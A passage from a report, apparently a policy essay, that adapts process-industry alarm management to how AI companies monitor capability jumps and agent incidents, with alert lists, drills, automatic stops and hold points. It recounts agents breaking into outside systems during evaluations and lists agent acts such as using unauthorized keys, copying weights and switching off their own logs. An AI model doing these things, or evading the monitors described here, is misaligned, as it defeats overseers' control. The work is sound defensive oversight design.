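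If progress were three times as fast as today, the company in that example would have about nine days before a new model went into wide internal use. Two of the six cases whose total delay is at least roughly known, GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, would have met that deadline. In both, staff were already paying close attention because they had just released an update or were in the middle of an important training run. In the slow cases, nobody expected anything to change.

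These eight cases are not a fair sample. Companies rarely announce that they caught a small problem on the first day, so the record probably makes them look slower than they are. But the record also leaves out problems that nobody has found, which have the longest delays. An outsider cannot calculate how far these two errors offset each other.

The known cases also depend on which companies searched for them. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published an account of its incident, and Axios notes that Meta also disclosed intrusions by its models in the weeks that followed. A company that never searched would appear to have had no incidents. Most of the dates also come from the companies themselves. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, to study its incident, but Forlini points out that they were asked to examine only July 7 to 13.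 That period ended six days before the alert that led to containment, and their review covers neither the advice of June 27 nor the response.

### Who may stop a run

At OpenAI in June, on-call staff advised on whether to stop the evaluation. OpenAI now plans to define who may pause or end an activity after an incident, isolate systems, and approve restarting them. The power to approve a restart may matter as much as the power to stop, because OpenAI resumed its evaluations on July 7 before it understood what had happened, and Enbridge's staff caused most of the damage at Marshall by restarting the pipeline.

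In June the run continued because staff were unsure, and OpenAI has since changed what they should do in that situation. It aims for its monitoring system to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiments concerned. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

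Enbridge had a similar ten-minute rule, and its staff avoided it by finding an explanation for the readings. OpenAI's rule is stricter as written, because it requires a conclusive explanation. But people paged at night by a system that is usually wrong will be tempted to accept a plausible one. The rule will work better if someone later checks a sample of the dismissed alerts, and if nobody is penalized for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

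A capability jump would be harder to handle this way. Thirty minutes is too short to rerun an evaluation, and the people on call may have no authority over what the company does next. Staff can pause a training run with little loss, but senior leaders decide whether to keep a new model from researchers for a month or to scale it up. At OpenAI, a group of safety leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses models' capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations. The company's leadership then decides, overseen by a board committee.

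Each extra level of management takes time, and the people at the top know least about the measurement. A company could save some of that time by letting whoever is on call hold a new model in testing until somebody has explained its scores, while allowing only senior leaders to release it. A false alarm would then delay the model by a few days, and the company would not need an urgent meeting about every high score.

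### What diagnosis requires

Staff need complete logs, the previous model for comparison, and access to what other teams have seen to diagnose a surprising result. Anthropic had the logs in July and found its incidents in two days. OpenAI had relevant observations from May and June, but the people leading the response in early July did not realize how important those observations were.

Staff also have to understand the work that produced the result, which is becoming harder as agents do more of it. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes both. It also finds that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code while people write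 fewer review comments per line. It cites randomized experiments in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well and were worse at finding faults.

The usual measures of automation don't capture any of this. Bodkin and colleagues point out, in discussing Anthropic's 26% figure, that a person can supervise and approve an agent's work without understanding it.

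Their proposed remedy, the comprehension audit, resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. An auditor with technical training, ideally from outside the company, picks a recent piece of research and studies it. The auditor then calls in the people responsible at short notice, so they have little time to cram. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, they have to explain how the work was designed, what the code does, why they made the main choices and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. No one has to know everything, as long as someone understands each important aspect of the work.

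If a researcher's agent tried five training variants overnight and restarted the two that crashed, an auditor might ask why the chosen variant did better, what caused the crashes, and what the agent changed before restarting. A researcher who had read only a summary would probably struggle to answer the last two questions.

The team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company must stop developing the work, and pause the release or internal use of anything that depends on it, until the team has learned what it was missing. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its right to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw existing releases. Failing would not harm anyone's career, because people who feared punishment would hide what they didn't know.

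The number of audits depends on how common poor understanding is. If a share f of projects would fail and the auditor picks n at random, then

**chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n.**

With 17 audits a quarter, the auditor would be 99% likely to find at least one failure if 25% of projects would fail. If only 5% would fail, the chance is 58%, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors also pick projects that show warning signs, such as large changes with little human review. Finding a single failure would still leave the company unsure how common failures are, because one failure in 17 random audits is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to almost 30%.

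The audits would test only part of what staff need to diagnose a capability jump. Bodkin and colleagues do not expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behavior, since nobody in the industry can do so reliably. That is a reasonable standard for research, but a team could pass without knowing why its model suddenly improved. The audits would also measure whether people understand their work, not how quickly they could use that understanding after an alert. An auditor could test some of this by giving the team an old, surprising score and timing how long they take to find out whether the gain was real.

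## Designing the alert list by alarm rationalization

A team that could diagnose one surprising score may still fail if forty other alerts arrive with it. Engineers in the process industries (oil, chemicals, power and similar) faced this problem first, and after accidents such as Milford Haven they wrote rules for deciding which alarms a control room should have. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published a guide in 1999, now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation (ISA) issued the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009, updated it in 2016 and has begun a third revision. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted ISA-18.2 for worldwide use as IEC 62682, whose current version is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

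All three reserve alarms for problems that need a timely response from the operator. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that every alarm should have a defined response and a limit that leaves the operator enough time to carry out that response.

### The procedure

The company first writes an alarm philosophy, which the drilling contractor at Pryor Trust didn't have. This document defines what counts as an alarm, how to set limits and priorities, and who may change them. The company then lists every candidate for an alarm, including measurements that don't have one yet but may need it. A team reviews the list one item at a time. At a plant, the team would include operators from different shifts, process and control engineers, and a facilitator who has no responsibility for that part of the plant.

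For each candidate, the team records the likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the action the operator should take and the time available. Emerson's *Alarm Rationalization* (2019), a white paper from a company that sells control systems, gives five conditions for keeping an alarm:

- Something unexpected has happened.
- Ignoring it would have a harmful consequence.
- The operator can do something about it, and has time to.
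- It matters in the plant's current state.
- No other alarm reports the same event.

Requiring that each alarm call for an action removes many candidates. Acknowledging the alarm, writing it in a logbook or watching the control system correct the problem doesn't count as an action, because none of these changes what happens next. By the same standard, "look into it" is not an adequate response to a capability alert, so the record has to specify something that the person can stop, hold or start.

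The team then sets the limit by working backward from the harm:

**limit = dangerous level − (rate of change × response time) − margin for error.**

The tank with room for forty more cubic meters was filling at two cubic meters a minute. If the operator needs ten minutes to close a valve, the alarm must go off while the tank still has room for at least twenty cubic meters. With a margin of ten, the team would set the alarm to go off when there is room for thirty.

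An alarm's priority depends on how bad the consequence is and how little time the operator has to respond. Emerson advises teams to consider only the direct consequence, because if they imagine every other protection failing too, almost every alarm becomes critical. Plants often rate too many alarms as high priority. *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods* (Guy, 2016) analyzes plant data in which the share of high-priority alarms was five to six times what the standards recommend.

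Before the new list goes live, the team can replay the past month's or year's alarms and count how many would have gone off under the new rules. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, recommends this check. Once the list is live, staff test the alarms periodically, track how the list performs, and put every change through an approval process so that nobody quietly widens a limit.

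Emerson estimates that a full review of one typical plant unit can take two operators, a supervisor and two engineers up to eight weeks, or about 200 person-days. Existing plants often begin instead with the sources that produce the most alarms. VanCamp (2016), in *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, describes a common pattern in which ten sources out of many thousands produce about 80% of all alarms.

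### The targets and the evidence for them

The standards give similar targets for how often alarms should go off.

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | About one, or two at most |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | Ten |
| Time in alarm flood | Under 1% |
| Low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for more than 24 hours | Fewer than five |

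VanCamp, a voting member of the ISA committee, writes that these numbers rest largely on what the companies represented on the committees had found practical, and that the numbers need more research. The IChemE Safety Centre justifies the target of one alarm in ten minutes on the grounds that an operator takes about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover.

Researchers at Louisiana State University later tested the rates. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010), 39 volunteers ran a simulated oil pipeline. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, they responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but more slowly at twenty. In a follow-up, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, 25 working operators did hour-long sessions with 15 to 30 alarms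 per ten minutes. At the highest rate, an alarm arrived every 20 seconds and took nearly 26 seconds on average to handle, so a queue formed.

This suggests the targets are cautious for alarms with a quick and familiar response. But the operators had nothing to do except answer alarms, and Chemical Processing points out that an alarm rate means little unless you know the rest of the workload. The experiments are also poor evidence about alarms that take days to diagnose.

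An average alarm rate can look acceptable even when floods leave the operator in serious trouble. In VanCamp's example, a plant averaged 16.5 alarms an hour overall, but 100.7 during floods and 7.9 the rest of the time. From these figures, the plant was in flood about 9% of the time, and more than half of its alarms arrived then. Even the target of under 1% of time in flood allows up to about seven hours a month, and the last eleven minutes at Milford Haven were only about 0.03% of a month.

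Engineers calculating a plant's safety often assume that an operator will fail to respond properly to one alarm in ten. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, finds no real justification for that figure. An AI company should measure its own failure rate, because using this one would be guessing.

### Filters and what they can hide

Some useful alarms go off too often. Suppose a vessel has an alarm at 80°C and its temperature hovers between 79.5 and 80.5. The alarm goes off every time the temperature rises past the limit, which engineers call chattering. With a deadband of two degrees, it goes off once and does not clear until the temperature has fallen to 78. If the deadband is too wide, though, the alarm stays on long after the problem has gone, and during that time it can't warn anyone of a new problem.

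Delays also reduce chattering. With a thirty-second on-delay, the alarm sounds only after the reading has stayed past the limit for thirty seconds. This filters out brief spikes, but it also leaves the operator less time to respond and hides any event shorter than the delay. Missing a short event is usually harmless when the reading is a temperature, but not when an agent can copy a password in two seconds. An off-delay keeps the alarm on for a while after the reading recovers, which merges many short alarms into one long one but can make a finished problem look current.

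Grouping combines related alarms into one. When the cooling pump in the earlier example stopped, the operator's list grew to 73 lines, and a single alarm for the whole cooling system would have been much easier to read. But if a second, unrelated fault occurred in the same system, the group alarm would already be on and the operator might not notice the new fault. The alarm should sound again whenever a new fault occurs in the group.

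Alarms for conditions that are normal in some operating states need a different kind of filter. Emerson gives the example of a steam generator that operators sometimes bypass. While it is out of use, low pressure, low water level and low flow are all normal, so software suppresses those three alarms. It keeps the alarms for high pressure and high level, which would be abnormal in any state. The software treats the generator as running if at least two of three flow meters show flow. If each meter is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the software will get the state wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if it classifies a running generator as off, the operator loses three alarms while they are needed. EEMUA includes an example of a hazard study for suppression, in which a team goes through the operating modes and the alarms that would be silent in each.

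At an AI company, a rule of this kind could suppress alerts during hacking tests only for attacks on machines inside the test network. That would be safer than the more obvious rule of suppressing all hacking alerts during the tests, which would have automated the mistake that OpenAI's staff made in June 2026.

Operators can also shelve an alarm, which hides it for a limited time, for instance while someone repairs a faulty sensor. This is much better than switching off the whole system, as the drillers at Pryor Trust did. But a shelved alarm disappears from the list while its cause remains, and people may shelve it again each time it comes back. IEC has requirements for recording shelved alarms, and also covers reviewing them at shift changes and detecting unauthorized suppression.

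Most of these techniques lower the average alarm rate more than the peak rate. Emerson cites a finding by the ASM Consortium, an industry research group, that a plant's peak alarm rate is not closely related to how thoroughly the plant has rationalized its alarms. Emerson concludes that only suppressing alarms according to the plant's operating state controls floods, and it sells software that does this. The finding is still plausible, because plants rationalize alarms one at a time.

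### Four hundred metrics

Now suppose that an AI company tracks 400 metrics of its automated research, checks each of them every hour, and sends an alert whenever a reading is more than three standard deviations from its expected value in either direction. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, 0.27% of them will be that far out by chance. That gives

**400 × 24 × 0.0027 ≈ 26 false alerts a day.**

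Real readings would not be independent, because many metrics depend on the same servers, agents and benchmarks. The average would stay at 26, but the alerts would come in clusters, with quiet days followed by a hundred alerts in an hour. The average would be higher if extreme readings are more common than the bell curve predicts, as they probably are for metrics like computing use.

Twenty-six alerts a day is one every 55 minutes, which would easily meet the plants' target. But diagnosing each alert takes three working days in the running example, so each day's alerts would take 78 working days to diagnose. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that its targets suit large plants with central control rooms and that other industries need to recalibrate them. An AI company could base its target on how much time its staff have. If the team can spare one working day a week for false alarms, and a first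 check takes half a day, the whole list should produce no more than two false alarms a week.

The company could cut false alerts to just over one a week by raising every limit to 4.3 standard deviations, but this would make real changes harder to detect. A metric that had risen by three standard deviations would exceed the old limit on half of its readings and the new one on only a tenth. It would be better to keep the limits reasonably tight and set them on far fewer metrics.

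### Forty candidates

Imagine that the company's staff propose 40 alarms, and a team of evaluation, training, safety and security staff goes through them.

The team rejects nine candidate alarms as duplicates. Five are scores on programming and mathematics benchmarks that already count toward the capability index. Two measure computing use by job and by account, which another candidate already covers, and two come from security tools that report the same network events as a third. The team is least sure about rejecting the five benchmark scores, since a jump in a narrow skill might show on one of them and barely move the index. It keeps separate alarms for the skills it fears most and leaves the five scores on the dashboard.

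Fourteen of the metrics have no defined action. They include experiments per researcher, agent-hours per human workday, spending on AI, the share of code that agents write, headcount, and the staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. If the number of experiments doubled overnight, nobody on the team could say what the person on duty should do. These metrics should be charted and reviewed regularly, but they shouldn't trigger alerts that wake someone up.

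Another five describe events that an agent could complete before a person had read the alert:

- An agent connects to an outside system that it has no permission to reach.
- An agent uses a password or key that nobody gave it.
- An agent starts a training run that nobody authorized.
- An agent copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
- An agent switches off its own logs.

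For these events, the company needs an automatic stop that doesn't wait for a person. Staff would still hear about the event, but the harm would no longer depend on how quickly they responded.

That leaves twelve alarms. The one for thresholds appears three times on the list, once for each ability.

| Alarm | Action | Act within | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores jump after a new checkpoint or tool | Hold the model or tool in testing | 1 day | High |
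| A model nears the threshold for research, hacking or biology (three alarms) | Start building the safeguards | 1 week | Medium |
| The automated monitor flags three times as many actions as usual | Run fewer agents until staff have reviewed the flags | 1 day | Medium |
| The capability index climbs faster than the old trend | Delay the next large training run | 2 weeks | Low |
| A large training run improves much faster than forecast | Pause at the next checkpoint and test it | 2 days | Low |
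| Agents do far better at real work than on similar tests | Apply the safeguards for the higher level | 1 week | Low |
| People correct agents half as often as before | Require a second reviewer for a sample of the work | 1 week | Low |
| Cheating or sabotage rises in tests | Return to an earlier checkpoint | 1 week | Low |
| Monitoring catches fewer staged acts of sabotage | Withdraw the agents' riskiest permissions | 1 week | Low |
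| A scheduled test does not run or returns no score | Run it by hand, and hold new models until it works | 1 day | Low |

The list includes a missing-test alarm because a metric that stops updating can never pass a limit, and its chart may look reassuringly flat. The slope-change alarm has low priority, even though an acceleration could be the most important event of the year, because priority sets which alarm people answer first when two arrive together, and a problem they have weeks to address can wait until the next day.

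The list has one high-priority, four medium-priority and seven low-priority alarms, which is more top-heavy than the target of 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. However, that target applies to the alarms that go off, and most of those would probably be for missing tests.

### Three complete records

The table below gives the full records for a step, a slope change and a threshold crossing. The times assume that the capability index rises 42 points a year, three times today's rate, and that scores have a standard deviation of two points.

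| | Step | Slope change | Threshold crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Small set of tasks, run daily and after every new checkpoint or tool | Capability index, weekly | Hacking tests, weekly, on the same scale as the index |
| Limit | One score more than 4 points above the fixed trend, and an average more than 3 points above it in three reruns that day | Cumulative sum above 10, with an allowance of 1, against the fixed trend | Best model within 16 points of the threshold |
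| Likely causes | Better model, new tool, more computing time, changed test software | Faster research, more computing power, training aimed at the benchmarks | Steady progress, or a step |
| If ignored | Staff widely use a model that nobody has assessed | Safeguards planned for the old pace arrive late | The model can do serious harm before safeguards exist |
| Time available | 9 days from the jump | 16 weeks from the change | About 15 weeks from the limit |
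| Owner | Evaluation engineer on call | Head of evaluations | Head of safeguards |
| First check | Rerun the previous model with the same software and tools | Look for the same rise in a measure that uses different benchmarks | Have a second team try to get a higher score |
| Action | Hold the model or tool in testing at once, then diagnose | Delay the next large training run and recalculate the threshold limits | Start the safeguards, and hold any model that reaches the threshold first |
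| Deadline | Hold within 1 day, explanation within 3 working days | Decision within 2 weeks | Start within 1 week, safeguards live within 14 weeks |

The reruns in the step record work like an on-delay. With daily testing, a four-point limit alone would give a false alarm about every 44 days. Also requiring three fresh runs to average more than three points above the trend reduces that to about once in 25 years, if the errors are independent. The combined rule still catches a five-point step on the first day about two times in three. The reruns remove only luck within a run, so a model that happens to suit these tasks keeps its advantage.

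The slope record uses one of the cumulative sums described earlier, which gives a false alarm about once every 18 years of weekly tests. If progress tripled, a successor would be finished in sixteen weeks and the alarm would take seven or eight weeks to go off, leaving about eight weeks to respond. That is enough time to allow two weeks for a decision, during which the head of evaluations can get a second measure.

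The limit for the threshold crossing comes from the same formula as the tank's. The company needs fifteen weeks: one to get a test result, one to check it and begin, and thirteen to build the safeguards. At 42 points a year, the best model would gain about 12 points in that time, and a margin of 4 covers most of the noise, so the limit is about 16 points below the threshold. It would be 8 points below at today's pace and 44 at ten times today's pace. The slope record therefore includes an instruction for its owner to recalculate the threshold limits, because a company that noticed an acceleration but left them unchanged would start on its safeguards too late.

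A margin of this size does not cover every jump. After a six-point jump, a model at the limit would reach the threshold in about twelve weeks, before the safeguards were ready, so the company would have to keep it in testing until they were.

### Does rationalization improve the response?

The best evidence from plants comes from a simulator study. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes how eleven working operators from an ethylene plant in Canada handled the simulated failure of a large compressor. During the shutdown, a valve stayed open although their screen showed it as closed, a fault much like the misread valve at Milford Haven. Each operator faced the situation with about 250 alarms and with about five, and with and without software that automated most of the shutdown. A different valve failed each time.

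Operators found the work much less demanding with five alarms. But the plant burned off about the same amount of gas before they identified the faulty valve, so the shorter list doesn't seem to have helped them find it sooner. This may be because the valve's false reading set off no alarm on either list. The automation, which cut the operators' control moves from about 120 to eight, reduced both their workload and the amount burned.

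The journal version, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022), reports that alarm design significantly affected workload and performance. But this result comes from a statistical test of both outcomes together, and a large enough change in workload can make that test significant even if performance stays the same. With only eleven operators, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

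Hospitals have studied the problem more often, because bedside monitors produce many alarms that need no action. Bonafide, Localio and colleagues ran a randomized trial in eight units of a children's hospital (*Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*). In four of the units, staff met to discuss the patients with the most alarms. Those patients had fewer alarms afterwards, but those units' overall alarm rate did not improve. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues changed the default alarm limits on an intensive care unit's heart monitors and trained the nurses, but found this was not enough to reduce alarm fatigue (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, 2016).

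Weaker studies often report larger effects. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* includes a study in which adjusting the limits for heart and breathing rates by 15% cut alarms that needed no action by 43%, without compromising patient safety. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, false alarms fell from 79.5% to 48.9% of all alarms after nurses were trained, but the number of true alarms rose from about 141 to 262. Training alone is unlikely to explain the increase, so the patients before and after were probably not comparable.

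Fewer alarms don't necessarily bring a faster response either. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* reports that average response times rose after changes in two intensive care units, from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds in one and from 3.2 to 4.7 seconds in the other. The analysis left out responses slower than 20 seconds, which should worry a hospital most. By contrast, *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* reports that nurses who used a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits more often than a control group and that their response times improved, though the study wasn't randomized.

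There is fairly good evidence that rationalization can reduce alarms and make the work easier, but much weaker evidence that people then act sooner or more correctly. None of these studies involved a security team, whose slow investigations most resemble diagnosing a capability jump. A company that shortens its alert list should therefore not assume that people respond better to the alerts that remain.

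### Measuring the response

Asking operators is the simplest way to judge an alert list, but their ratings can differ widely. EEMUA includes a questionnaire in which operators rate how useful each alarm is. Atkinson tested an earlier edition of the questionnaire by giving operators the same simulated faults in the same order. Agreement between their ratings was only 0.18 in one scenario and 0.20 in the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Of the thirteen operators who rated one alarm, two said it required action, three said it required a check, three said they merely noted it, and five said it was of little use.

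Timing what people do is more reliable than asking them. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues filmed nurses responding to critical alarms and also gave them a questionnaire. An AI company could similarly send unannounced test signals and time the responses. IEC covers periodic alarm testing, but testing the alarm alone shows only that the software works, not whether anyone acts on it.

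For the step alarm, someone outside the monitoring team could have software add five points to every score of a new checkpoint. An invented drill might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The first false score appears. |
| 3 p.m. | Three reruns confirm it, and the alarm pages the engineer on call. |
| 3:20 p.m. | The engineer acknowledges the alarm. |
| Tuesday, 11 a.m. | A rerun of the previous model shows that the test software is not to blame. |
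| 11:30 a.m. | The engineer orders a hold. |
| 4 p.m. | The last team loses access to the model. |

The alarm was acknowledged within twenty minutes, but the hold took effect 25 hours after the alarm, an hour past the deadline. The engineer waited for the diagnosis before ordering the hold, although the record calls for the hold first. The order then took four and a half hours to reach every team. Response time has to be measured until the last copy of the model is out of use, because staff can easily miss a copy, as OpenAI's staff did in July.

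A few successful drills are weak evidence that the company responds reliably. If it responds in time to all of twelve test signals, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that it responds in time at least nine times in ten, it would need 29 successes in a row, which would take about seven months of weekly drills or more than two years of monthly ones.

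Drills may lead staff to dismiss a real alarm as another test. To prevent this, the person who planted the signal should reveal the drill only after the team has acted. If the action would be very costly, such as halting a company's largest training run, the drill can end when someone with authority gives the order.

The company also needs to record every real alarm and whether staff acted in time, acted late, dismissed it with a reason, or never responded. If an alarm has gone off ten times and nobody has ever taken the action listed for it, either the limit or the action is wrong. When staff discover a real jump some other way, they should find out whether the list had no alarm for it, the alarm didn't go off, or someone ignored it, because each failure needs a different fix.

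Limits also go out of date, because each new model can saturate a benchmark or change how noisy its scores are. The team should recheck the limits with every major release and record who approved each change. Otherwise the limits may drift from the written policy, as they did at Pryor Trust.

### Jumps that nobody foresaw

The main objection to this method is that the team can only write records for jumps it has imagined. A model might become very good at persuading people, or at coordinating with copies of itself, while all twelve measurements stayed normal. Rationalization could make this worse if the only metric that would have shown the jump was one the team had rejected because nobody could name an action to take in response.

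Keeping alerts on all 400 metrics would not solve the problem. Staff would have to find the strange reading among 26 false alerts a day, and the 400 metrics might not cover a truly new ability either. The company can instead use some of the time that the short list saves for an open-ended review.

Once a month, for example, two people who don't own any of the alarms could spend a day looking for changes that no alarm covers. They would go through the rejected candidates and the metrics that had moved most, read a random sample of agents' work, and ask researchers what had surprised them. They would also try the newest model on untested tasks. If they found something, the company could hold the model while staff investigated, and the team would consider a new alarm.

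Such a review is slow. If it were held monthly, a jump would wait fifteen days on average before anyone looked, but the company would have only nine days before wide internal use if progress were three times as fast as today. Reviewing each new model before its release to staff would be better timed, but would leave less time for the unexpected to show up in ordinary work. Reviewers would also have the usual trouble detecting rare signals. Because they have no list to work from, nobody can calculate what share of unforeseen jumps they would catch. Planting test signals would help only a little, because whoever plants a signal has already foreseen it.

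## When a machine has to act before a person can

An alarm list is useful only if somebody has time to respond. The team in the last example replaced five of its forty candidate alarms with automatic stops because an agent could copy a password before anyone read the alert. Most cases are less clear, but other industries have rules for when to stop relying on a person. Chemical plants limit how much an operator's response can count in a safety calculation, and nuclear plants don't count it at all unless the operator has a minimum amount of time to act.

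### The credit for an operator's response

Chemical engineers use a method called layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often a fault will occur and multiply that by the chance that each independent safeguard fails:

**accidents per year = faults per year × chance that the first safeguard fails × chance that the second fails, and so on.**

An operator who responds to an alarm counts as one safeguard, with the one-in-ten failure rate that Atkinson questioned. Engineers rarely claim a better rate, however good the staff are, so it is best treated as the most credit an operator can get. To earn that credit, the alarm must work independently of whatever failed, and the response must be written down and practiced. If the response takes longer than the time available, the operator gets no credit. A second alarm to the same operator usually adds none, because a person who misses the first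 may well miss the second too.

Suppose the valve on the tank sticks open once every ten years. With an operator, the tank overflows about once a century. If the company will accept only one overflow in 10,000 years, something other than a person must make overflows another 100 times rarer. That could be a separate level switch that closes a second valve and fails no more than one time in 100.

Britain's nuclear regulator expects a reactor's safety systems to need no human help for about thirty minutes after an accident begins. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 also sets minimum times, based on the type of accident and what the operators have to do. Operators may act sooner, but the design can't depend on it. The delay also helps prevent hasty mistakes by giving operators time to find out what is wrong before they act.

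An AI company could use its own drills to set a similar limit. In the running example, staff need five and a half days to diagnose a jump, decide what to do and halt the runs, so the company should not count on them to prevent harm that could happen within a week of an alert. For slower harms, it should still expect them to fail one time in ten, or about once a decade if a dangerous jump occurred every year.

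### Stops and holds

Two controls can take the place of a quick human response. An automatic stop halts a run as soon as a measurement passes a limit. A hold point pauses a run, or delays the wider use of a model, until the model passes certain tests and a named person agrees. Builders use hold points too, for instance when an inspector has to approve the steel in a foundation before anyone pours the concrete.

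| | Automatic stop | Hold point |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An agent does something forbidden, such as starting an unauthorized training run | A new checkpoint or tool is ready for wider use, or a run reaches a planned stage |
| Action | Software halts the job and withdraws the agent's keys | The model or tool stays in the test environment |
| Restart condition | A named person has found the cause and fixed it | The model has passed its tests, and a named person signs |
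| Cost of a false stop | Idle chips and some lost work | Staff work with the older model for longer |

Automatic stops work best when the trigger is a clear fact, such as whether someone authorized a training run. Capability scores make poor triggers because they are noisy, and a limit low enough to catch a modest jump would keep halting runs when no jump had occurred.

A company can also make stopping the default when people are slow. OpenAI is building a system that will end an evaluation if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time. It also uses a second model that can stop a single action. Before an agent does something that needs special permission, this model reviews the request, then blocks it or asks a person to confirm. OpenAI tried this reviewer on records of the July incident, and in early experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

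With a hold point, the harm that monitors are trying to prevent can't begin until the company releases the model, so it doesn't matter whether diagnosis takes three days or thirty. In the running example, the company would test the new model on the first day, read the results on the second, and then spend three days on diagnosis and two on the decision. The process would take a week no matter how fast research was progressing. The hold begins whenever a new model or tool arrives, so nobody has to notice a jump first.

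A hold still helps only if someone notices the jump. If none of the tests covers the new ability, the company will release the same model a week later. A model on hold can also do harm during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, when a hold would have been in force. A company that uses hold points therefore also needs automatic stops inside the test environment.

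*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the most detailed design for a hold. The developer sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a fingerprint that identifies its exact weights. For a fixed period afterwards, ten days at first and perhaps ninety eventually, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The rule applies once a model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a large improvement into small ones. In an emergency, the auditor may release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that is already causing damage.

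Training may continue during the wait. annawang argues that if it had to stop, developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also keep discovering better methods that they couldn't yet use, and progress could jump when training resumed. But if training continues, a model may already be out of date when its test ends.

### Who may restart, and on what conditions

Both controls depend on their restart conditions, because a company that restarts too early loses most of the benefit, as OpenAI did in July 2026. The British institute did better after its own incident, pausing its riskiest hacking evaluations and naming three things it would do before resuming: control internet access more tightly, monitor the evaluations as they run, and rethink their design. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports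 that the institute had made these changes by October 1 and could resume most of its evaluation work. The institute had published the conditions in August, so outsiders could check the restart against them.

The requirement for a named person has a precedent in 2024, when an international group of scientists proposed that no AI should improve itself or other AI without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* notes that nobody has settled what would make such approval meaningful. A hold point partly answers this, because the person signs off against tests and pass marks that the company wrote before it saw the results. It would also help if that person were not waiting to use the model. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* also recommends that developers not rely on AI to assess the safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust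 that AI.

The conditions should also cover the case where nobody finds the cause. Lermen (2026) observes in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that researchers can catch a model misbehaving without knowing how to fix it. If staff can restart only by explaining the problem, they will be under pressure to accept a weak explanation, as they were at Marshall. They need another way to restart, such as returning to an earlier checkpoint.

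### What a false stop costs

The following comparison uses invented prices. A training run uses 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, or $30,000 an hour in all. An automatic stop halts the run by mistake, and an engineer takes four hours to clear it. The run also loses the half hour of work done since its last checkpoint, so the mistake costs 4.5 × $30,000 = $135,000.

A hold costs money differently, because the chips can do other work in the meantime and the company loses only the productivity the new model would have added. If the company spends $20 million a day on research and the model would make that research 5% more productive, each day of the hold costs $1 million, and two weeks cost $14 million. The hold is a false stop if the model turns out to be safe.

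| | Automatic stop | Two-week hold |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one false stop | $135,000 | $14 million |
| False stops per year | 52 | 3 |
| Cost per year | $7 million | $42 million |
| Share that must be real to be worth it, if each real one prevents $1 billion of harm | 1 in 7,400 | 1 in 71 |

On these figures, a hold costs about a hundred times as much as an automatic stop, so a company can afford many automatic stops but should save long holds for models that are clearly better than the previous one. The figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but a hold would still cost more when the model is better. If the model made research 50% more productive, a two-week hold would cost $140 million. Staff would therefore have the strongest reason to cut a hold short after a large jump, when the company needs it most.

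The two-out-of-three rule for the steam generator's flow meters can also reduce false stops. Suppose an AI company has three monitors, each of which gives a false alarm in 1% of runs and misses 10% of real problems. If their errors are independent, requiring two of the three to agree cuts false alarms to 0.03% of runs and missed problems to 2.8%. But three monitors built on the same language model would tend to make the same mistakes, and most of this gain would disappear.

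### Software that reads for people

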